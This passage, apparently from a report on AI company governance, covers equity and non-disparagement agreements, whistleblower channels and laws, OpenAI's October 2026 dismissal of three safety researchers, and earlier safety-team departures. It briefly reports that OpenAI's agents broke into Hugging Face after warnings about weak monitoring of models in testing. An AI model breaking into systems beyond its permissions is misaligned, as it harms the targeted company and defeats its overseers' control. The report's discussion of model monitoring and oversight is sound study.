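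In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that its policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. If the allegations are correct, the agreements restricted private reports to a regulator as well as public criticism.

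### Anthropic's clauses and the terms since then

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there in the summer of 2024 that some former Anthropic employees had signed clauses they were not allowed to mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He accepted that the practice conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June. He also said that past signatories could now disclose that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

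McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his had very explicitly said he could not. Anthropic had released him from it by then. People leaving Anthropic had less to lose than those leaving OpenAI, because they could refuse to sign without risking pay they had already earned. But both companies had kept the agreements hidden, and both changed their practices within weeks of a public accusation or shortly before one.

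The two companies have since announced terms that let departing employees keep their vested equity whether or not they criticise their former employer. They still lose whatever has not vested, so resigning remains very expensive for some people even without a clause that punishes criticism. At Anthropic's listing price, the employee in the earlier example would give up $8.6 million by resigning, about five times what Kokotajlo thought he was giving up.

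### Stock options and whistleblowing in other industries

The best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from accounting scandals. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the share trades at $60, an employee can gain $10 by using the option. If a scandal pushes the share down to $45 before she does, she loses that whole gain, while a shareholder loses a quarter of her money. Employees with options can therefore have an even stronger interest in the share price than employees with shares.

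Call and his colleagues studied 784 shareholder actions over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with similar ones that had not faced such allegations, and with the same companies in other years. According to the trade publication CFO, misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options equal to an average of 2.49% of all shares between the start of a violation and its discovery. That was about 50% more than the comparison companies' 1.62%. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller difference of 14%, evidently from another comparison.

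Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more stock options during the violation were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. This is the result most relevant to AI companies. But Sloan (2016), in a published response, called the evidence largely circumstantial and in several respects puzzling. A company that exaggerates its profits looks successful and may grant more options because it is hiring. Companies with fewer whistleblowers may also have committed violations that fewer employees could see. The sample also could not include frauds that were never discovered, where options would have worked best at preventing whistleblowing.

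*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that those who monitor a company's accounts seem to pay closer attention when ordinary employees receive large equity grants. This scrutiny works against concealment, so options might make outsiders more suspicious even if they also discourage insiders from speaking up.

Equity could even encourage whistleblowing. The conference paper *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that people who hold shares for the long term should want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. But it also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock, which can be sold at any time, reduced whistleblowing. Perhaps people who can sell before a scandal breaks have less need to prevent it. An AI researcher whose shares are locked up for years would lose a lot if her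 company caused a disaster, so she could have a financial reason to object early.

We should be careful about applying any of this to AI safety. When someone exposes false accounts, investors learn that the profits were not real, and the share price usually falls. Investors may learn little new from a warning that AI is dangerous, and some may take it as a sign that the technology is powerful. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. Anthropic's board valued a share at $71.43 at the end of that month, above the $58.90 that investors had paid in May, and the indicated price on a private trading market was $85.10 on 9 October. The price might have risen further without Coxon, but employees who stay silent to protect their shares may be overestimating how much criticism would lower their value.

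### Employees who have already sold

Share sales can also reduce the financial risk of dissent, because employees keep the proceeds even if the company's valuation later falls. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of equity, an average of roughly $11 million each. The company had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum.

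People with more savings also suffer less from losing the same amount of money. Economists often assume that wellbeing grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. On that assumption, losing $2 million of unvested equity by resigning would hurt an employee with $200,000 in savings much more than one with $10 million.

ln(2.2 / 0.2) ≈ 2.40 and ln(12 / 10) ≈ 0.18

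On this assumption, the loss hurts the first employee about 13 times as much. A large share sale could therefore lower many people's thresholds for speaking without changing anyone's opinion about safety.

The safety resignations fit this pattern only loosely. Most of the researchers who resigned from Google over safety had probably vested, but Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left before anything vested. Money seems to affect when people leave and how many do, but a few will leave however much money they lose. Wealthy employees can also retire quietly, and if the most worried ones do, the company loses people who might have objected from inside. A better test would compare the share of employees allowed to sell in October 2025 who signed the open letters of 2026 with the share of newer colleagues who did. Nobody has published such a comparison.

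### Pledges to charity

Many Anthropic employees have promised part of their shares to charity, and the company matches their donations. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The lower rate applies to staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later. TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could come to about $53 billion. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* draws attention to the cost to other shareholders.

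A pledge to donate shares gives an employee less of a selfish interest in the share price, but it may not make her more willing to speak out. Suppose she has promised $1 million of shares and the company adds $3 million. If the price falls by 10% before the donation, the charities lose $400,000, while she loses nothing she meant to keep. Someone who believes this money would save lives may worry about it more than her own savings. She also has an unselfish reason to stay until more of her shares vest, because she can only donate shares she owns. These reasons weaken after the donation, especially if the charity sells the shares.

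TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. These organisations could employ researchers who leave AI companies, which would make leaving less frightening. But an organisation that depends on Anthropic shares may hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

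At OpenAI, many workers moved unsold equity into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit and let them recommend recipients later. Donors cannot take the equity back, so for this equity, a fall in OpenAI's valuation affects only how much they can give away.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A listing most clearly helps former employees. While a company is private, they usually depend on it for a chance to sell their shares, and OpenAI's exit papers show how a company can use that dependence against them. Once a company is listed and any restrictions end, they can sell through an ordinary broker, so a critic who has left Anthropic will no longer need its goodwill to sell her shares.

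The restrictions last for some time, however. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on listing day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists more than a dozen later dates on which various shareholders may sell more. The co-founders must hold most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

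After the early opportunities to sell, most employees will have to use trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Staff may set up a plan only while they have no important inside information, so a researcher who has just discovered an undisclosed danger cannot set one up to sell her shares before she speaks. Any plan she already has may continue, but the rest of her wealth depends on how investors react to the news.

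Requiring preset plans for share sales makes it harder for employees to sell before speaking out, but it may also help more of them find out that something is wrong. Anthropic was considering this rule in July 2026 because it wanted employees to keep sharing information freely after the listing, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that relays reporting by The Information. Dario Amodei speaks to staff at length twice a month and often writes bluntly on the company's internal messaging system. Without preset plans, the company might have told employees less in order to prevent insider trading, leaving them with less knowledge of a model on which to base an objection.

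A listing also shows everyone what their shares are worth every day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their second day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so an employee with 100,000 shares saw their value fall by $2.3 million. If the price falls 5% on the day a colleague gives a warning, she will know that the warning may have cost her about $440,000. In a private company she might never have noticed a loss. Many employees already keep quiet because they fear what colleagues will think, so a visible price could make public criticism harder even for people who have sold all their own shares.

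Anthropic's staff still earn most of their units over four years, but the units now become shares with a market price, so an employee can calculate what she would lose by resigning next month. If the price falls far enough, her unvested units may no longer be worth staying for. More people could then resign, though those who stay might become more protective of the value that remains.

OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to list its shares. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Greg Brockman expected the company to be ready to list in 2027. By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors had shown less interest than it hoped, and it had lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion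 to $1.25 trillion. If its board or safety committee stops an important release shortly before the listing, many employees will again have a large sum depending on an event that the decision could delay. They would have much the same financial reason to close ranks as in November 2023, although those who sold shares in October 2025 could better afford to side with the board or committee.

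## Internal reporting channels, legal protection and dismissals

Employees who are in a position to object still need someone to report their concerns to. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who took it from The New York Times. In October, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. This suggests that the two employees had noticed a real gap, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, because people who build monitors after an attack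 know what to look for.

### From a manager to a regulator

A *reporting channel* is an official route for raising a concern with management, the board or a regulator. What happens to a concern depends on which route the employee takes.

| Route | Who sees the concern | Who can stop it | What the employee learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | The manager and anyone the manager tells | The manager, or the executives who set the schedule | Usually an answer in person |
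| **Hotline** | Legal or compliance staff | Whoever decides whether to investigate | Whatever the company chooses to tell her, unless a law requires more |
| **Board** | Directors, often through a summary | A majority of directors, or whoever writes the summary | Often nothing, because board discussions are confidential |
| **Regulator** | Officials | Officials who lack the power or the wish to act | Often little while an investigation is open |

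A manager can settle some concerns in an afternoon, for example by adding a test. But in the Hugging Face case, the people who heard the warning also wanted to release the models on time. Through a hotline, staff can raise a concern with someone who has no release date to meet, though that person usually works for the company's lawyers and may know too little about AI to judge whether a model is dangerous.

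Taking a concern to the board does not guarantee action either. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, staff told OpenAI's management and directors before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that people with access to the source code could see the details of projects they did not work on. They feared that a foreign government could exploit this. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in his division to security infrastructure. An employee who raised the problem in 2022 could not easily have known whether the directors had considered her concern and disagreed, or never discussed it.

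### What the companies have published

In late 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or HR teams, or an anonymous hotline, and they don't need permission to contact a regulator. Around the same time Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive would go to the board. Anthropic's promise is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only one set of safety rules, but it specifies who must handle the reports.

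Google DeepMind's staff can use the reporting channels in Google's public code of conduct, which include an anonymous helpline. The code also bans retaliation. Meta has a public code with ways to report misconduct too. Both companies wrote these codes mainly for problems such as bribery and harassment, so a researcher who thinks a model is too good at finding software flaws might reasonably be unsure whether the codes cover that concern.

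The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, found in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* that, of the companies it compared, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the press exposed its exit agreements. The comparison is now more than a year old. It also covered what companies had disclosed, which doesn't show whether they act on the concerns staff report.

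### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, where four still worked, and two from Google DeepMind, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The signatories argued that AI companies had only weak duties to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with the public. They said staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

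The signatories did not think existing whistleblower laws solved this. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that those laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

Suppose that in 2024 an accountant at an American AI company found that managers had invented revenue. The accountant could report this as fraud, which is a crime. Suppose also that a safety researcher there found that a new model gave useful help with making a dangerous virus, and that managers meant to release it anyway. No federal law required the company to test the model or hold it back, so the researcher could report only a decision she thought reckless, even though her discovery might matter far more.

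The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and support open criticism as long as staff protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who went public after official channels had failed.

The last demand is hard to apply because people can disagree about whether a channel has failed. If a researcher reports a danger and receives a careful answer that she thinks is wrong, her employer will say that the process worked. The exception for trade secrets is also a problem, since a warning about a model may not convince anyone without technical details. But without some right to go public, managers could end any dispute by rejecting the employee's concern.

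### What the new laws cover

| | Concerns covered | Main gaps | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Contractors, and employees whose jobs do not involve serious safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
| **EU rules** | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | Dangers that breach no EU rule | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
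| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US)** | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Companies' duties to publish safety information | Pending in Congress |

SB 53 partly addresses the Right to Warn letter, because it protects employees who report dangers that are not illegal. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The protection applies to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

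This protection doesn't cover an engineer on the payments team who reads about a dangerous test result in a shared chat. California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a violation of the law, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their report. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not show a report to an executive accused in it. An employee with a complaint like Mira Murati's about Sam Altman could therefore reach OpenAI's directors without going through him, if the complaint concerned a catastrophic risk and the law covered the employee's job.

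In court, an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps employees, because the company knows far more than they do about why it dismissed them.

The EU protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and must normally tell whoever made a report, within three months, what they have done about it. People can go public if nobody acts on their report in time or if the public is in imminent danger. The rules generally protect only reports about breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. It is much less certain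 that these rules would help someone in San Francisco who works for an American company.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They would only need to reasonably believe that they were reporting a covered problem, which could include a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety. The bill would therefore protect the payments engineer. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending in November.

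If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. They have promised more oversight of AI companies, but it is unclear whether they will prioritise the bill.

Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. If it passed, employees would have fewer breaches of SB 53 to report, even if the law's ban on retaliation survived.

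Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, a listed company may not punish an employee for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders. If a company tells investors that it tests every model before release, an employee who knows that it doesn't can report the safety problem as suspected fraud.

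Usually, though, none of these laws protects an employee who shares confidential details with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI suspected three of its employees of doing this in the autumn of 2026.

### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can supervise a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the steps it writes out as it works through a problem. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

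OpenAI did not name the three people it dismissed. It said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The BBC, in a report carried by KBC, understood that the company had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The BBC did not identify its source, and OpenAI was saying the same thing, so the report may not be independent confirmation.

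The researchers replied a week later with an open letter and a series of posts. OpenAI's research leaders then said that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also told NPR the three had violated its policies more than once. OpenAI has not published the details.

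Each of the three has described being given a different reason.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | How he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator | This was his job, and nobody gave him an example | Signal, the messaging app he used, was not approved, but this was not the only reason |
| **Balesni** | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The same answer about Signal |
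| **Wang** | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had not removed the access when she asked, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

Korbak and colleagues add that Wang told the executive within minutes that she had opened the message. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

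Later in October, The Wall Street Journal reported how the investigation had begun, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information had described a technique in OpenAI's model Astra that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

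Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and the three deny being the source. They also say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They had little reason to leak this story, since they wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor, and they say the article undermined that work.

Both men had official reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had let METR examine how its agents attacked Hugging Face and had made Korbak the technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. But permission to talk to Greenblatt did not necessarily allow them to share any information they chose or use any app.

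Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three disclosed a secret, or that OpenAI used the investigation as a pretext. Both sides accept that Korbak used Signal and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The automatic deletion of messages is harder to interpret, because Korbak calls it a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley, but it also destroys evidence that could have cleared him.

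Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). His claim is easier to believe because the company refused to give details and all three had pushed for outside scrutiny or slower development. But hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the call to pace AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them in large numbers, so public criticism alone was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed.

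Balesni later wrote that part of him wished the cause had been just a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. He didn't offer this as his explanation, but I find it plausible, though the evidence cannot confirm it. Investigators looking for a leak will naturally start with people who talk to outsiders, and at an AI company many of those people are safety researchers. Safety researchers could therefore be the most likely to lose their jobs even if nobody wanted to punish them for their views.

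SB 53 would probably give them limited help. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access, and he could argue that this contributed to his dismissal. But he would have to show that the complaint concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The law does not protect what he wrote to Greenblatt.

### What happened afterwards

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had disclosed, to whom, and why this justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The Democrats were then in the minority, but from January their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony.

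The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to retreat from Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell well short of the pledge. The evaluators work on short pilot projects, have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of its staff. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

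The terms also limit what an employee can achieve by talking to an evaluator. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo may therefore be able to publish an employee's claim that managers skipped a test only if documents support it.

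Anthropic made a different arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's staff should share information with METR's evaluators, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as the internal designs of models. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out equally clear rules, so that employees would not have to guess what they might be fired for sharing. The exception for model designs has a drawback, because a model's design can determine whether people can monitor it at all.

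### Earlier dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email in which she had told colleagues to stop working on diversity documents. She says that Google fired her.

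About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. Google later changed some of its procedures but did not publish the findings, and Gebru did not return. In February 2021 the company dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had searched her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

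In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his account that he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says he had sent directors a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed rather than warned because of the memo. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

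In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia with hiding a recording device in a room where executives met. The charge is unproven and does not show why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, but it makes his worry about foreign spying look more reasonable.

In the cases of Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers of 2026, the company cited its rules on information. Those rules protect real secrets, but safety researchers routinely send drafts to outsiders and ask them for advice. If many employees break a vague rule and managers enforce it against only a few, even an honest investigation will look selective. Sayidali and colleagues describe a related problem in the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee,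 which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to establish whether her objection played a part.

### How colleagues respond

About 2% of the roughly 135,000 employees of Google's parent company signed the protest against Gebru's dismissal, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the one against Altman's in November 2023. Gebru's dismissal did not threaten anyone's shares, and no executive organised a campaign to bring her back. But her colleagues could read the paper and much of her correspondence with managers, so they could judge whether Google had treated her fairly.

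OpenAI's employees had much less information in October 2026. A colleague who trusted Korbak still could not rule out that the company had found something serious. Mowshowitz observed in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that former employees condemned the dismissals while current ones did not comment. Current employees may have stayed silent because they were afraid, because they thought the company was right, or because they knew too little to judge.

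The direct evidence of fear comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak said colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Dent reports that Wang told those still at OpenAI that they "could be next, without being told why". Neither researcher is a neutral witness, and nobody has surveyed the staff.

Even so, an unexplained dismissal probably deters more people than one with a clear reason. Colleagues who don't sell secrets have nothing new to fear when someone is dismissed for selling them, but if nobody knows what the offence was, anyone who has spoken to an outsider may feel at risk. The employee in the earlier example has $2 million of unvested equity and would sign a letter as long as her expected loss stays below $50,000. If she now puts the risk of dismissal at 5% instead of 1%, her expected loss rises from $20,000 to $100,000,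 and she no longer signs. OpenAI also lost three people who were willing to criticise it under their own names, and others may have been waiting for someone like them to go first.

Fear may lead staff to disagree anonymously rather than stop disagreeing. The researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who called for a pause in training that November spoke to Axios anonymously. We can't tell how many of them would have spoken openly before October.

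### Whether good channels keep disagreement inside

A channel that people trust should reduce public splits, because an employee who can get a test added has less reason to go to a newspaper. Evidence from other industries gives some support. Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), studied records from a company that runs hotlines for American firms. Firms whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run firms may both encourage reports and get into less trouble. Lawsuits are also an imperfect guide to AI safety, because the worst harms may not have happened yet.

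Internal channels will not resolve every dispute. Managers can take a concern seriously and still decide to release the model. If the lawmakers' account is right, this happened to the two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring. A researcher who believes the decision endangers millions of people may then go public because she has tried everything else. In such cases a good channel delays a split but doesn't prevent it, and it gives her a record of having raised the concern internally.

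A formal channel also does little by itself to make open criticism normal. OpenAI had a published policy and a hotline in September 2026, but Korbak was encouraged to post his criticism by the sense that he and his colleagues were free to speak. After his dismissal, staff had to guess whether they still were. Mowshowitz argues that the company can now restore confidence only through actions that are hard to fake, such as clear rules on working with outsiders and visible careers for people who keep objecting.

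## Safety teams and group departures

Most employees of an AI company rarely have a safety concern to report, but a safety team's job is to find problems. What the team achieves depends on its place in the company and its powers. Its members may work as a separate team or inside product teams, and their head may report to the chief executive or to the head of research. The team may be able to block a release or only advise against it.

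### Where an objection goes

Suppose a researcher finds in March that a model due out in April is good at breaking into computers. If she works in the team that trains the model, she can start changing the training that week, but the manager who decides on her promotion also wants an April release. If she works in a separate safety team, her manager has no launch date to meet and can give her a year to study dangers that no current product poses. But she may see the model so late that the only remedy left is to delay its release.

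A separate safety team is more likely to leave as a group. Its members share a leader, talk every day and find out at the same time that managers have turned them down. Managers can also dissolve the team with a single memo. Researchers spread across a company tend to lose influence less visibly. One is given a product task, another has a test cut from the schedule, and neither hears what happened to the other.

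The reporting line determines who settles a disagreement. If the heads of safety and research both report to the chief executive, either can appeal to him over computing resources or release dates. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the two may compromise faster, but the chief executive may never learn that they disagreed. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up, which would add a level above the chief executive. Such a committee would depend on insiders for information, as OpenAI's old board did.

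The power to block a release mainly affects bargaining. If safety staff want eight more weeks of testing and product managers want none, a head of safety with a veto can insist on all eight. But the company may take the veto away if she delays every launch, so the two sides might settle on three weeks. Without a veto, she gets whatever delay the managers will grant, and her strongest remaining threat is to resign, which she can do only once.

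At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group advises on releases and senior managers decide, although the Foundation's safety committee can overrule the managers. Even a compulsory review works only if managers submit the model. An Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reports that OpenAI's directors learned of a breach of the deployment safety board's protocols before they dismissed Sam Altman.

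### The departures that created Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had far more influence at OpenAI than most safety staff do. Dario Amodei was vice-president of research, Daniela Amodei ran safety and policy, and Tom Brown was lead author of the paper on GPT-3, then the company's most powerful language model. They could shape what OpenAI built but did not control its direction or contracts.

One dispute concerned Microsoft's first investment, in 2019. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The first item was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the provision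 existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and a colleague then had to confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Amodei stayed at OpenAI until December 2020, and in 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling products. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The two accounts are compatible if the deal made him lose trust in Altman but was not what finally made him leave. OpenAI's announcement was friendly and said that the group's new project would probably focus more on research than on products.

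Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, raised $124 million in May 2021. Leaving OpenAI as a group had made each person's decision easier, because nobody had to give up close colleagues or look for work alone. It also meant OpenAI lost model builders and people concerned about the models' risks at the same time.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and the team no longer existed.

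Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team worked within an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

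The wording of the promise makes it hard to say how badly OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the 20% would be spread evenly over the four years or come mostly in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, it owed 20 over four years. An even spread would provide 5 units a year, or about 4 in the ten months that the team existed. The team could therefore have received far less than 20% even if OpenAI was on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem rather than to the team itself, and it expected "many teams" to contribute.

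According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure uses the same total, the team got less than half of what an even schedule would have given it. The refused requests are stronger evidence than either percentage, because a company saving most of its contribution for later has little reason to keep turning down a team asking for more now.

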